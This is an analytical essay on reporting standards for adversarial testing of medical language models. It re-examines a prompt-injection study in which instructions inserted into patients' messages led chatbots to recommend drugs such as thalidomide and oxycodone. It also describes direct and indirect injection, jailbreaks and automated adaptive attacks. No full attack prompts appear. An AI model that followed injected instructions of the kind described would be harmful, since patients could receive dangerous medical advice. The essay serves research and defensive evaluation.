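# Reporting standards for adversarial testing of language models in clinical research

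## What are adversarial tests of medical language models, and what are reporting guidelines for?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. Clinicians use these models to draft notes and to support triage in emergency departments, and patients ask them health questions directly. Most tests of these models measure how often they answer ordinary questions correctly. In red teaming, or adversarial testing, testers instead search for inputs or conditions that make a model behave harmfully or wrongly. The practice comes from cybersecurity, according to the systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026).

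Published medical work of this kind is very recent. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of how medical models perform on altered, confusing or hostile inputs. They found none from 2023, six from 2024 and 27 from the first three quarters of 2025, and more than half of the 33 were preprints. Medical journals usually require a study-design label for such work and often require researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what the paper must state. Most of these labels and guidelines predate red teaming in medicine.

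In an invented example, a hospital uses a discharge-summary assistant, which reads a patient's chart and the referring doctor's letter and drafts the summary that the patient takes home. The patient is allergic to penicillin. Someone has added text to the referral letter that is invisible on a screen, and the assistant's draft leaves out the allergy.

### Forms of adversarial testing

The hidden text is a prompt injection, text slipped into a model's input that the model treats as instructions, often without the user's knowledge. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system, from indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material such as a web page, an email or an imported clinical note. The hidden text in the referral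 letter is an indirect injection. The paper cites an experiment in which instructions embedded in text or images made models markedly worse at detecting malignant lesions.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model past its own safeguards. For example, a member of staff might request a dangerous dose as part of a short story, hoping that the discharge assistant will answer what it would otherwise refuse. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) instead use "jailbreak" for any incorrect, unsafe or biased answer that their tests draw out, including a wrong answer to an examination question.

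A misleading-premise test puts a false medical claim into a question and checks whether the model accepts it. For example, a doctor might ask the model why a patient with no allergies received a substitute for penicillin, when the chart records a penicillin allergy. The doctor may be tired and have misremembered the chart, without meaning any harm. Chang and colleagues therefore separate misleading prompts, which 49% of their studies used, from prompts designed to exploit a weakness in the model, which 39% used.

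Clinicians can also do the searching themselves. A pharmacist and a junior doctor might spend an afternoon giving the assistant untidy charts like those they see at work, with the allergy recorded only in a nursing note. Crystal Chang and colleagues published the best-known exercise of this type in 2025. According to *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers tested two generations of ChatGPT's underlying model with 376 cases based on clinical notes. About a fifth of the responses were inappropriate, and roughly half of those contained hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. In *The PIEE Cycle* (2025), Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic proposed a step-by-step procedure that clinicians without a technical background could follow, though they had not yet validated it when they published.

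In automated adaptive testing, software does the search. An attacking program would rewrite the referral letter, read the assistant's draft, and rewrite the letter again until the allergy disappeared from the draft or the program ran out of attempts. Pan and colleagues built such a system and ran it on 15 models. For examination questions, their attacking program chose among six ways of altering the question for up to five rounds, basing each choice on the model's previous answers.

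### What an attack experiment consists of

Each of these tests rests on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what the system is assumed to trust. In the invented case, the attacker wants the patient to receive a harmful drug and can edit a letter before it reaches the hospital, but cannot log in to the hospital's systems. The assistant trusts an outside letter as fully as the hospital's own notes. If any of these details were different, the finding would mean something else.

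A published example shows why readers need the details of a threat model. In one experiment in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) assumed that malicious code in a patient's browser alters the patient's message before it reaches the model. Code with that much control could presumably also rewrite the model's answer on the patient's screen, without having to manipulate the model. An attacker who can only edit a referral letter has to manipulate the model, so the model's own resistance matters much more against that attacker.

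The control condition runs the same cases without the attack to show how often the model fails anyway. Lee and colleagues ran one for every scenario. At the main decision point of the simulated conversations, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues and in 4 of 108 controls, so the attack clearly caused most of these failures. Its effect was less clear at the follow-up question in the opioid scenarios. The unsafe recommendation persisted in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but 10 of the 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice. Without the controls, a reader would have attributed all 18 failures to the attack.

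An adversarial test needs a judge, which may be a person or another language model, to decide which responses count as harmful. Model judges make very large experiments practical, but their accuracy varies with the task. Pan and colleagues compared theirs with board-certified clinicians and found near-perfect agreement on privacy breaches (a Cohen's kappa of 0.952, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But their detector for medical hallucinations classified 81.9% of 260 test cases correctly.

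The judge also needs a rule for deciding which responses fail, and the right rule depends on who is asking. Corbeil and colleagues tested models from the standpoint of patients, clinicians and general users, because a specific dose that is useful to a doctor may be dangerous to a patient. Their judge scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On patients' questions, they treated a score of 2 as safe because their policies did not require outright refusal. A stricter team could have accepted only a score of 1 and reported more failures from the same responses.

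These parts are used to calculate the attack success rate, the number usually given in the abstract. It is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, counted as successful under a stated scoring rule. Suppose the testers of the discharge assistant prepare 50 referral letters for patients with a penicillin allergy. The assistant omits the allergy from 20 drafts when the letters contain hidden text and from 5 drafts when they do not. The attack success rate is 40%, compared with a background failure rate of 10%.

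### Guidelines, appraisal tools and labels

A reader can weigh a figure like that only if the paper gives the threat model, the controls and the scoring rule. Reporting guidelines exist to get such information into print. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020), an article from the UK EQUATOR Centre, quotes the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". It dates the first guideline for clinical trials, CONSORT, to 1996. The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), an international academic group, now keeps a searchable database of more than 700 reporting guidelines, trains authors and supports the teams that write new guidelines.

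Unlike one editor's list of preferences, a reporting guideline must be "developed using explicit methodology", according to the EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?*. The network's *Developing your reporting guideline* describes the usual sequence. Developers first search the literature for candidate items. They then often run a Delphi survey, in which experts rate the items over several rounds and can add missing ones. At most 30 people then meet for one to three days to settle the final list. The wider group should include statisticians, journal editors and patient representatives, and at least a quarter of it should be experts in the subject. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* followed this pattern, with a scoping review of the literature and a large international survey in three rounds.

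The procedure makes a guideline credible for the type of study its developers had in mind, but it also limits the guideline to that type. For example, experts who meet to discuss models that predict heart attacks have little reason to propose an item on what an attacker can access.

A completed checklist also does not show that a study was done well. Suppose the testers of the discharge assistant state openly that they tried one letter once, ran no control and judged the draft themselves. Their reporting is complete, but it describes weak evidence. Quality-appraisal tools are meant for judging how well researchers did a study. They include forms for rating the risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in a study's conduct pushed its result in one direction. People often use reporting checklists for this purpose instead. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools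 for assessing quality*, admits doing so in an analysis of trial abstracts, and points out that nobody had validated the checklists as measuring instruments. Logullo and colleagues add that scorers do not agree on a pass mark, so one team may call a paper well reported at 70% of items and another only at 80%. They name one exception, TRIPOD, the guideline for prediction models, whose developers published a separate scoring form.

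There are more tools for reporting clinical AI studies than for appraising them. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools: 26 for reporting, 16 for critical appraisal, two for study quality and two for risk of bias. Only two of the 46 covered studies of chatbots.

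A study-design label is the name that a journal or author gives to the type of study, such as quality improvement, cross-sectional or randomised trial. Journals use it to choose the reporting checklist. BMJ's *Reporting guidelines* page pairs quality improvement studies with the SQUIRE guideline and prediction models with TRIPOD. Where JMIR Publications requires a checklist for a design, authors must upload the completed form with the manuscript. Practice varies, and the ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026), the common rules of many medical editors, only tell authors to find out whether a journal asks for one. Peer reviewers then use the guideline to spot missing information. Appraisal tools are usually used later, when other researchers gather the published studies into a systematic review. Of the nine reviews of chatbot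 studies that Cabello and colleagues examined, four used a risk-of-bias tool that Cochrane, the evidence-review organisation, designed for randomised trials.

Red teaming is hard to fit into this system because researchers do not agree on what type of study it is. In 2026, two teams published very similar experiments in which they hid text in scientific manuscripts to see whether it would change language models' peer reviews. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) called their study quasi-experimental and followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for clinical prediction models, although they had built no such model. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* was published as a "quality improvement study", the label that Lee and colleagues had also used. The BMJ pairs that study type with SQUIRE. Newer guidelines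 that are closer to the subject include TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models, CHART for chatbot studies and CONSORT-AI for trials of AI systems.

### Four claims a red-teaming paper can make

The items a checklist needs depend on what researchers are claiming. The most modest claim is an existence claim, that a failure can be produced at least once under stated conditions. For the discharge assistant, one draft that omits the allergy is enough if the researchers identify the assistant's version, describe the conditions, keep the output and show that the allergy stays in when the hidden text is removed. Because a language model can answer the same input differently each time, it is worth repeating the test a few times both with and without the hidden text. Lee and colleagues met this standard in a small experiment on three leading models of 2025. Under attack, the models recommended thalidomide,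 a drug that causes birth defects, to a simulated pregnant patient in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 15 control runs. Fifteen runs of a single scenario are enough to show that the failure exists. Finding no failure would not show that none exists, because the researchers may not have looked hard enough.

"The assistant omits the allergy in 40% of attacked cases" is a test-rate claim, meaning that it gives the rate of a failure on a defined set of tests. Readers need to know how the authors chose the 50 letters, how many times they ran each one, what the judge counted as an omission and how often the judge was wrong. They also need to know the denominator. Pan and colleagues report that 94% of answers to medical examination questions failed under their robustness test, but they attacked only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The 94% is therefore the share of correct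 answers overturned within five rounds of attack, not the share of medical questions that models get wrong.

A claim that one model, version or defence is safer than another requires the same cases, the same judge and the same effort from the attacker. Adaptive testing makes these conditions hard to meet. In Pan and colleagues' study, each model faced questions drawn from those it had already answered correctly, and the attacking program chose different moves against different models. Stronger models may therefore have faced harder questions than weaker ones. Equal limits on the number of rounds help, but a reader would also want the results for the questions that every model initially answered correctly.

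Hospitals care most about care-risk claims, which are claims about how likely patients are to be harmed when the system is used in care. The attack success rate is only one of the numbers needed to support such a claim. Suppose that one referral letter in 10,000 contains hidden text, that the assistant then omits the allergy 40% of the time, that the discharging doctor misses one in ten of these omissions, and that one in twenty missed omissions leads to an allergic reaction. Multiplying these invented figures gives two reactions per ten million discharges of allergic patients. If an attacker instead tampers with every letter from one clinic, the risk for that clinic's allergic patients rises to one in 500, even though the attack success rate is still 40%.

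Evidence on the other links in that chain is scarce. Chang and colleagues judged that only 11 of their 33 studies used scenarios resembling real clinical interactions, and concluded that the research cannot yet support inferences about deployment. Their criterion, whether a practising clinician could plausibly pose the question, is somewhat hard on security research, because a letter with hidden text is written by an attacker and not by the clinician who uses the assistant. Their conclusion still holds, because a study of hidden text cannot be used to estimate how many patients would be harmed if it leaves out how the text would get into a chart and who might catch the error.

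A paper on the discharge assistant could make any of these four claims, and an abstract can shift from one to another within a sentence. Which of these claims can a reader check using current labels and checklists?

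## What does a medical red-teaming study do and report?

The prompt-injection experiment by Lee and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, is a useful example to study closely because it has controls and the paper reports enough of its counts for a reader to redo the arithmetic.

### The main experiment

The team wrote 12 clinical scenarios, each with a target substance that the attack tried to make the model recommend. Five targeted red ginseng alone, for patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, cancer, rectal bleeding or an infection in pregnancy. Four targeted oxycodone, a strong opioid, for complaints such as a cough or a tension headache. The remaining three, which were more dangerous, targeted meperidine for a patient whose antidepressant interacts badly with it, thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, and methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy.

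Five board-certified clinicians, all of them authors, agreed on a harm level for each scenario: moderate, high or extremely high. They considered the likely consequences, whether the damage could be reversed, and whether regulators advise against the drug. The article mentions no grading of the severity of individual answers, so a successful attack in an "extremely high-harm" scenario may have produced anything from a hedged suggestion to a firm recommendation with a dose. A later benchmark, *MPIB* (2026), with 9,697 test cases and results for 13 models, scores attack success and serious clinical harm separately. The two rates can differ. A larger share of the failures were only moderately severe when the malicious instructions arrived in retrieved documents than when the attacker typed them in directly.

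Each dialogue followed a six-turn script. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment at turn 3. The model made its main recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. In the attacked dialogues, software added instructions to the patient's message at turn 3, after the model had assessed the complaint. Lee and colleagues used two attack strategies. In the moderate and high-harm scenarios, a "context-aware" attack used the patient's details to make the target substance seem reasonable. In the extremely high-harm scenarios, an "evidence-fabrication" attack supplied invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources.

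The researchers tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), which they describe as common in health services with few resources. They ran each of the twelve scenarios on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, producing 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls.

At turn 4, the models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in all 36 of their attacked dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36. By turn 6, the manipulated recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues (69.4%): 14 for Claude 3 Haiku, 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini.

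The persistence figure is more informative than it looks, because the patient asks about safety after the attack and before persistence is measured, giving the model a chance to correct its answer. But the figure's denominator includes the six dialogues in which the attack had already failed. If none of those six later turned unsafe, 75 of the 102 successful manipulations (73.5%) persisted.

### The test on flagship models

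In October 2025 the team tried a modified attack on the leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In this version of the thalidomide test, malicious code in the patient's browser added the instructions to the opening message, and the conversation ran to turn 4. Each model had five attacked runs and five controls. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all five attacked runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed in four. The article reports these results as "5 of 5 scenarios", but they are five runs of one scenario.

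The article also reports that the injected content lasted a mean of 4.0 turns for GPT-5 and Gemini and 2.8 for Claude. These dialogues had only four turns, so 4.0 is the highest possible value. Claude's lower mean is what one would expect if the content appeared later and then stayed, so it doesn't show that the model was recovering from the attack. In the four runs where the attack on Claude succeeded, the content first appeared at turn 2 three times and at turn 3 once. If it then stayed until the end, it lasted three turns in three runs and two in the other, which gives a mean of 2.75. In the one run where the attack failed, the content appeared and Claude then corrected itself.

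Lee and colleagues use this test to argue that the resistance of Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused thalidomide in all three of its attacked runs, "proved limited". The test cannot show that, because it did not include Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a different model from the same company, faced a different attack at a different point in the conversation. Its failures might come from the change of model or the change of attack. Running both attacks on both models would have separated these explanations.

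### Recounting the results

The article's results for high and extremely high harm do not match its table of scenarios. The table lists three moderate, four high and five extremely high-harm scenarios, and the methods section gives the same numbers. Each scenario accounts for nine attacked dialogues (three models, three runs each), so the denominators should be 27, 36 and 45. The results section reports 33 of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 of 45 for high harm.

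The failed attacks show the correct order of the figures. All six were on Claude 3 Haiku. Three were the thalidomide runs, which are extremely high-harm, and the other three were spread over the two cough scenarios, which are high-harm.

| Harm level | Scenarios | Attacked dialogues | Failed attacks | Success rate, recounted | Success rate, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 0 | 27/27 (100%) | 27/27 (100%) |
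| High | 4 | 36 | 3 | 33/36 (91.7%) | 42/45 (93.3%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 3 | 42/45 (93.3%) | 33/36 (91.7%) |

The two labels appear to be swapped. If so, the correct figure for extremely high-harm scenarios is 93.3%, and the 91.7% that the abstract gives for them belongs to the high-harm group. As of early December 2026, the journal does not appear to have published a correction or a letter about this.

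A difference of 1.6 percentage points hardly matters in itself, but it changes the pattern. In the printed figures, the attack's success rate falls steadily as the harm rises, which could suggest that the models' safeguards work slightly better when more is at stake. In the recounted figures, the success rate in the most dangerous scenarios is slightly higher than printed, and there is no steady fall.

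The results by clinical category have a similar problem. The text reports 45 dialogues for ginseng and 18 for pregnancy, but the table's categories would give 36 and 27. The most likely explanation is that someone moved the pregnant patient with an infection, whose target was ginseng, from one group to the other. The attack succeeded in 24 of 27 pregnancy dialogues (88.9%) under the table's grouping, compared with 15 of 18 (83.3%) in the text. A figure caption gives 36 attacked dialogues for each of the four categories, which would make 144 altogether, but only the opioid category had 36.

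The article also gives two different counts of control failures at turn 4. It first reports 4 failures in 108 controls, but the next paragraph reports only one, in an opioid scenario. The background failure rate is therefore either 3.7% or 0.9%. With 102 failures under attack, the attack's effect is very large on either count.

One of the discrepancies affects whether a result is statistically significant. In the meperidine scenario, the unsafe recommendation persisted to turn 6 in five of nine attacked dialogues and in none of the nine controls. The results section gives a P value of .06, and the discussion gives .03. The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the attacked dialogue and its control had different outcomes. In all five such pairs, the attacked dialogue was the unsafe one. If the attack had no effect, either dialogue in each pair would be equally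 likely to be the unsafe one, so the chance of it being the attacked dialogue in all five would be 1 in 32, or .03. A two-sided test also counts the chance of it being the control in all five, which brings the total to 1 in 16, or .06. The methods section specifies two-sided tests with a threshold of .05, so .06 is the right value and the result is not statistically significant.

The discussion also suggests that models may correct themselves more readily when a drug is acutely toxic, because persistence in the meperidine scenario was "limited". Persistence occurred in five of nine meperidine dialogues (56%), slightly more than the 50% in the opioid scenarios, which the article calls "moderate". Many of the opioid controls also contained poor advice at that turn, while none of the meperidine controls did. If anything, these figures count against the suggestion, but nine dialogues are too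 few to settle it.

Two statements about why the attacks worked also conflict with the data. According to the discussion, fabricated evidence contributed to the success rates at all three harm levels, but the table lists that strategy only for the extremely high-harm scenarios. In the recount, fabricated evidence succeeded in 42 of 45 dialogues and the context-aware attack in 60 of 63. Each strategy had its own scenarios, so the experiment cannot show which was stronger. The discussion section also includes the claim that Claude 3 Haiku resisted recommending other drugs in the thalidomide category, which covers drugs that US regulators had ruled out in pregnancy. Methotrexate is the only other such drug in the scenarios, and none of the six failed attacks involved it, so Claude 3 Haiku must have recommended it every time.

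None of these errors undermines the main result. Most look like mistakes in copying numbers from a spreadsheet to a manuscript. A reader can find them by checking the numbers by hand against the table, but not from the abstract alone.

### From the results to the conclusions

Because the paper used paired controls, its evidence that the attack can work extends well beyond the thalidomide test on flagship models. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded at least once in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and scenario, the exception being Claude 3 Haiku with thalidomide. Together with the flagship results, this is strong evidence that prompt injection could make several companies' 2025 models give dangerous medical advice.

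The 94.4% is harder to interpret because it is an average over 12 scenarios that the team wrote. Of the 108 attacked dialogues, 45 were attempts to get ginseng recommended, and all 45 succeeded. A set with fewer ginseng cases and more like thalidomide might have produced a lower figure, at least for Claude 3 Haiku. Also, three runs of the same scenario are not three independent cases.

Lee and colleagues go further, concluding that the flagship results show patient-facing use of medical language models "remains premature" and that the risks are "an imminent threat that current safeguards cannot address". These are claims about risk in patient care, but the experiments did not measure how often attackers can alter patients' messages, whether the medical products built on these models have their own filters, or what patients do with the advice. The experiments used general-purpose models and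 scripted patients, and the paper lists the absence of clinician oversight among its limitations.

The harm levels may even be misleading here, because the less alarming scenarios may be more likely to end in injury. In most countries, a patient who accepts a chatbot's advice to take thalidomide still needs a prescriber and a pharmacist to agree. But anyone can buy red ginseng, and a patient with cancer who takes it in place of treatment could be seriously harmed without anyone else having a chance to intervene.

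The discussion also extends the findings to models that read electronic health records, where it says an attacker could manipulate patients "without privileged access". Neither experiment placed instructions in a record or any other retrieved document. Both attacks altered the patient's own message on its way to the model, which requires access to the software between them. Attacks through retrieved documents are a real concern, and *MPIB* tests them directly, but Lee and colleagues' success rates cannot be assumed to apply to them.

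There is a reasonable case for the paper's caution, because a hospital does not need to know how common an attack is to reject a system so easily turned against patients. "Premature" could then be a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof, and many clinicians would share it. But that judgement would need its own argument, including some account of what patients lose by going without the system. The paper's recommendation that health services require red teaming before deployment is better supported, because it needs only the finding that models which gave almost entirely safe advice in the controls failed badly under attack. Ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

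### How the figures travelled

Most people will learn of this study through a press release or a news story, and some of that coverage exaggerates several of its claims. Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), a release from the hospital where several of the authors work, repeats the swapped percentages. It also says that manipulated answers persisted in more than 80% of cases across all three small models, but the paper reports 38.9% for one of them, Claude 3 Haiku.

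Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) repeated the persistence error and added that more than 94% of "tested interactions" produced unsafe responses. Half of those interactions were controls, and 106 of all 216 dialogues (49%) were unsafe at turn 4. Milton's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, for the Australian Science Media Centre, mistakenly gave the overall 94.4% as the rate in moderate and high-risk cases, alongside the abstract's 91.7% for extremely high-risk ones. That mistake is easy to make because the abstract puts the overall and subgroup rates side by side without their denominators.

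The largest change came in a database of AI incidents. The OECD entry *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) classifies the study as an "AI Incident" with physical injury as the type of harm. It cites the high success rates as evidence of "realized risk rather than mere potential". The entry's text is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official views. No patient took part in the study, and nobody was injured. Anyone who used such a database to count injuries from medical AI would include a laboratory simulation in the total.

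### What the article states and what it leaves out

The article reports the names of the six models, their knowledge cut-off dates, the months of testing, the number of runs, the point at which the attack entered the conversation and the statistical tests. The team withheld the full attack prompts and the experiment logs, but editors and qualified reviewers can request them. The public supplement has the dialogue templates and a redacted version of one attack. Withholding the prompts limits misuse, but without the logs, ordinary readers cannot read the models' answers and judge whether they were unsafe.

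That would matter less if the article explained how the team judged them. Its main text does not identify the judge, who could have been one author, several clinicians or another language model, and does not mention whether the judge knew which dialogues were attacked. The scoring rule is also unclear. The methods section counts any "unsafe or contraindicated recommendation" as a success for the attack, while a figure caption refers to recommendations of the targeted product. If a model in a control dialogue suggested codeine for dental pain, this might count as a failure under the broader rule but would not under the narrower one, because the target was oxycodone. This difference might explain the two counts of control failures, though nothing in the article confirms it.

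The main text also omits the sampling settings, which affect how much a model's answers vary from run to run, and any standing instructions the models received before the conversation. A real medical chatbot would normally have such instructions, often including safety rules. The article describes the flagship attack as "refined" but doesn't report how many versions the team tried first. An attack that works only after fifty revisions is still evidence of a vulnerability, but it implies much more effort for an attacker than one that works at the first attempt.

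The journal's publisher asks for some of this. According to AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?*, authors who use AI in a study should provide the prompts, their sequence and any revisions. They should also report "adherence to a relevant reporting guideline if followed", which leaves them free to follow none. The main text of Lee and colleagues' article names no guideline, not even SQUIRE, the usual one for quality improvement studies. EQUATOR Network's *The SQUIRE reporting checklist* advises authors to describe, at the end of their methods section, how they used it. Lee and colleagues' methods section ends instead with the knowledge cut-off dates of the flagship models.

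## Is a red-teaming study quality improvement?

Lee and colleagues call their experiment a "quality improvement study", but health services researchers normally use that term for studies that try out changes to care and measure whether care gets better. For example, a ward that often records allergies late might add a question to its admission form and count the late entries before and after. According to the EQUATOR Network, most research on whether such changes work takes place in hospitals and measures the process of care, such as how promptly staff record an allergy.

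### What SQUIRE covers

The second version of SQUIRE (2015), the reporting guideline for quality improvement, covers "system level work" meant to improve the quality, safety or value of healthcare. It calls for methods that can show whether the intervention caused the outcomes. According to the EQUATOR Network's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the guideline, its developers revised the 2008 original by interviewing users, holding two consensus meetings and trying out drafts with authors. The revision emphasises the theory behind an intervention, the context in which people carry it out, and the study of whether it worked.

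The 18 items follow the order of an article. The team on the allergy ward would begin with the local problem, perhaps that staff recorded a third of allergies more than a day late. It would explain why it expected a new question on the form to help, and describe anything about the ward, such as staffing or leadership, that might affect the result. It would describe the intervention in enough detail for other hospitals to copy it. The team would define its measures, show how reliable they were, and explain how it ruled out other causes, such as a new records system introduced the same month. It would also report changes to the form during the project, unintended effects, costs, and whether the improvement was likely to last.

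Much of this has no counterpart in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The models' weakness was not a local problem at a particular hospital, and the scripted conversations had no ward or staff for the paper to describe. In SQUIRE's glossary, an intervention is meant to change how a healthcare system performs "for the better". Lee and colleagues introduced only an attack, which was meant to make the models perform worse. They did not try a defence and test again. Their measurements at turns 4 and 6 show whether a manipulation lasted through one conversation, but not whether anything improved over weeks or months.

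The checklist works better if "intervention" means the attack. Authors would then have to explain how they established that the attack caused the failures, which calls for a control condition. They would also have to define an unsafe answer, report how reliably the judge recognised one, and describe any changes to the attack during the project. If Lee and colleagues had worked through SQUIRE, they would probably have noticed that they had left out details about their judge and the earlier versions of their attack. But no item specifically covers what the attacker can access, which version of a model the researchers tested or how many attempts they made, so a paper could satisfy SQUIRE and still leave out its threat model.

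According to SQUIRE's notes, including some items may be "inappropriate or unnecessary", and the EQUATOR Network advises authors to state why an item does not apply. A red-teaming team that followed this advice would have to state that it studied no care setting and tested no improvement, and readers would find that information useful.

Parts of the guidance support a broader reading of "quality improvement". SQUIRE's glossary defines a system broadly enough to include anything from one patient and their doctor to the whole health market, so a commercial chatbot that answers patients' questions could arguably belong to one. Not every quality improvement report has to test a change, either. The EQUATOR Network's *12. Ethical considerations*, which explains SQUIRE's ethics item, uses as its example a British study of how often hospital staff recorded patients' vital signs. The study found that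 staff were not following the hospital's monitoring protocol. Finding a failure can apparently count as improvement work, but this failure was in a working hospital, whose managers could act on it. Lee and colleagues tested models outside any service, so the lack of a care setting is a better reason to reject the label than the lack of an intervention.

### How the JAMA Network uses the label

The JAMA Network, which published Lee and colleagues' paper, encourages authors to choose a reporting guideline based on the type of study and its use of AI. The AMA Style Insider post lists six guidelines, including ones for clinical trials of AI, medical imaging and prediction models. None is specific to adversarial testing, and SQUIRE is not on the list.

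Four other papers on language models in *JAMA Network Open* show more clearly what "quality improvement" usually means there. All four teams used that label and followed SQUIRE, and each studied a tool in a particular health service. For *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024), Stanford researchers gave clinicians draft replies to patients' messages and surveyed them before and after the pilot. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (2024) describes a Colorado health system's trial of a similar tool in nine clinics. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) covers six health systems, where clinicians answered surveys before and after 30 days of using software that drafts their clinical notes. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic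 Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by a model and some by physicians, while NYU Langone Health prepared to introduce the tool.

Lee and colleagues do not explain why their study counts as quality improvement. Perhaps the alternatives looked no better. The EQUATOR Network's *SQUIRE 2.0 (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence)* page lists 12 commonly used guidelines, including ones for randomised trials, case reports and animal research, but none for attacks on software. Quality improvement at least includes safety, and Lee and colleagues wanted to make medical chatbots safer. An editor might also have followed the journal's practice with other studies of language models. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* carried the same label, which fits it even less well because that experiment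 concerned the review of manuscripts, not patient care.

### Labels on other adversarial studies

Other teams have given similar experiments different names. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical prompts to see whether models would elaborate on them. In engineering, assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so readers may expect the paper to set a safety requirement and judge whether the models met it. A search for failures can be worthwhile without either.

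Omar was also the first author of a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* whose title includes "a cross-sectional benchmarking analysis", according to the reference list in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how the team analysed more than a million prompts across nine models to see whether the models would repeat false medical claims. In medicine, a cross-sectional study examines a population at one time, such as a survey of how many adults have high blood pressure. The term suits language models in one respect, because companies keep updating them and any result applies to a particular time. The idea of a population fits less well, because researchers who write or select the false claims also determine how hard the test is. The result is therefore a rate for that particular test rather than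 a prevalence, however many prompts they run.

Modi (2026) uses a similar label, "cross-sectional evaluation", for a test of whether six consumer chatbots would produce health disinformation. The label fits a little better there because the public uses all six products, but the failure rate still depends on the choice of prompts.

In hospitals, an audit compares actual practice with an agreed standard. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* uses the word for a test of five chatbots in which researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation. Readers who see the word "audit" might wrongly suppose that the failure rate describes what users ordinarily encounter. The term fits Allaf and Ozcan's *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) better. They put the same 100 orthodontic questions to five models,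 and 45 of the questions named something that does not exist. Any substantive answer to those 45 was wrong by design, which gave the audit a fixed standard. They called it an "item-matched audit", and "item-matched" means that all the models faced the same questions, which helps readers compare them.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) is subtitled "Multicenter Comparative Study". Drawing on several hospitals can strengthen a test that uses medical records, but it adds little to the adversarial part, which tested whether seven models would generate disinformation.

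Plainer descriptions are more accurate. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Crystal Chang and colleagues report a "proof-of-concept healthcare red teaming event" that produced a benchmarking dataset, a fixed set of prompts that others can run on later models. Lee and colleagues also describe their design as a "controlled simulation". Readers can tell from this phrase that the conversations were artificial and that the researchers ran controls, which they can't tell from "quality improvement".

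### Does the label mislead?

Lee and colleagues' abstract uses the quality improvement label in the same sentence that describes a controlled simulation. Readers of *JAMA Network Open* who might expect a quality improvement study to concern a working health service, as the papers on draft replies and AI scribes do, can therefore see immediately that this one does not. The abstract's reference to "commercial medical large language models" is more misleading than the label, since the team tested general-purpose models. The worst misreading of the study was an OECD database entry that recorded it as an incident. That entry relied on the success rates, and there is no sign that the label caused the error.

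SQUIRE may also draw attention away from the attacker and towards outcomes, because its items cover measures and results in detail but not threat models. It probably had little influence on Lee and colleagues' article, whose main text never mentions it. The article also includes a threat model for the flagship test, but the main experiment lacks an equally specific account of how an attacker would reach the conversation. A checklist designed for attack studies would have prompted the team to supply one.

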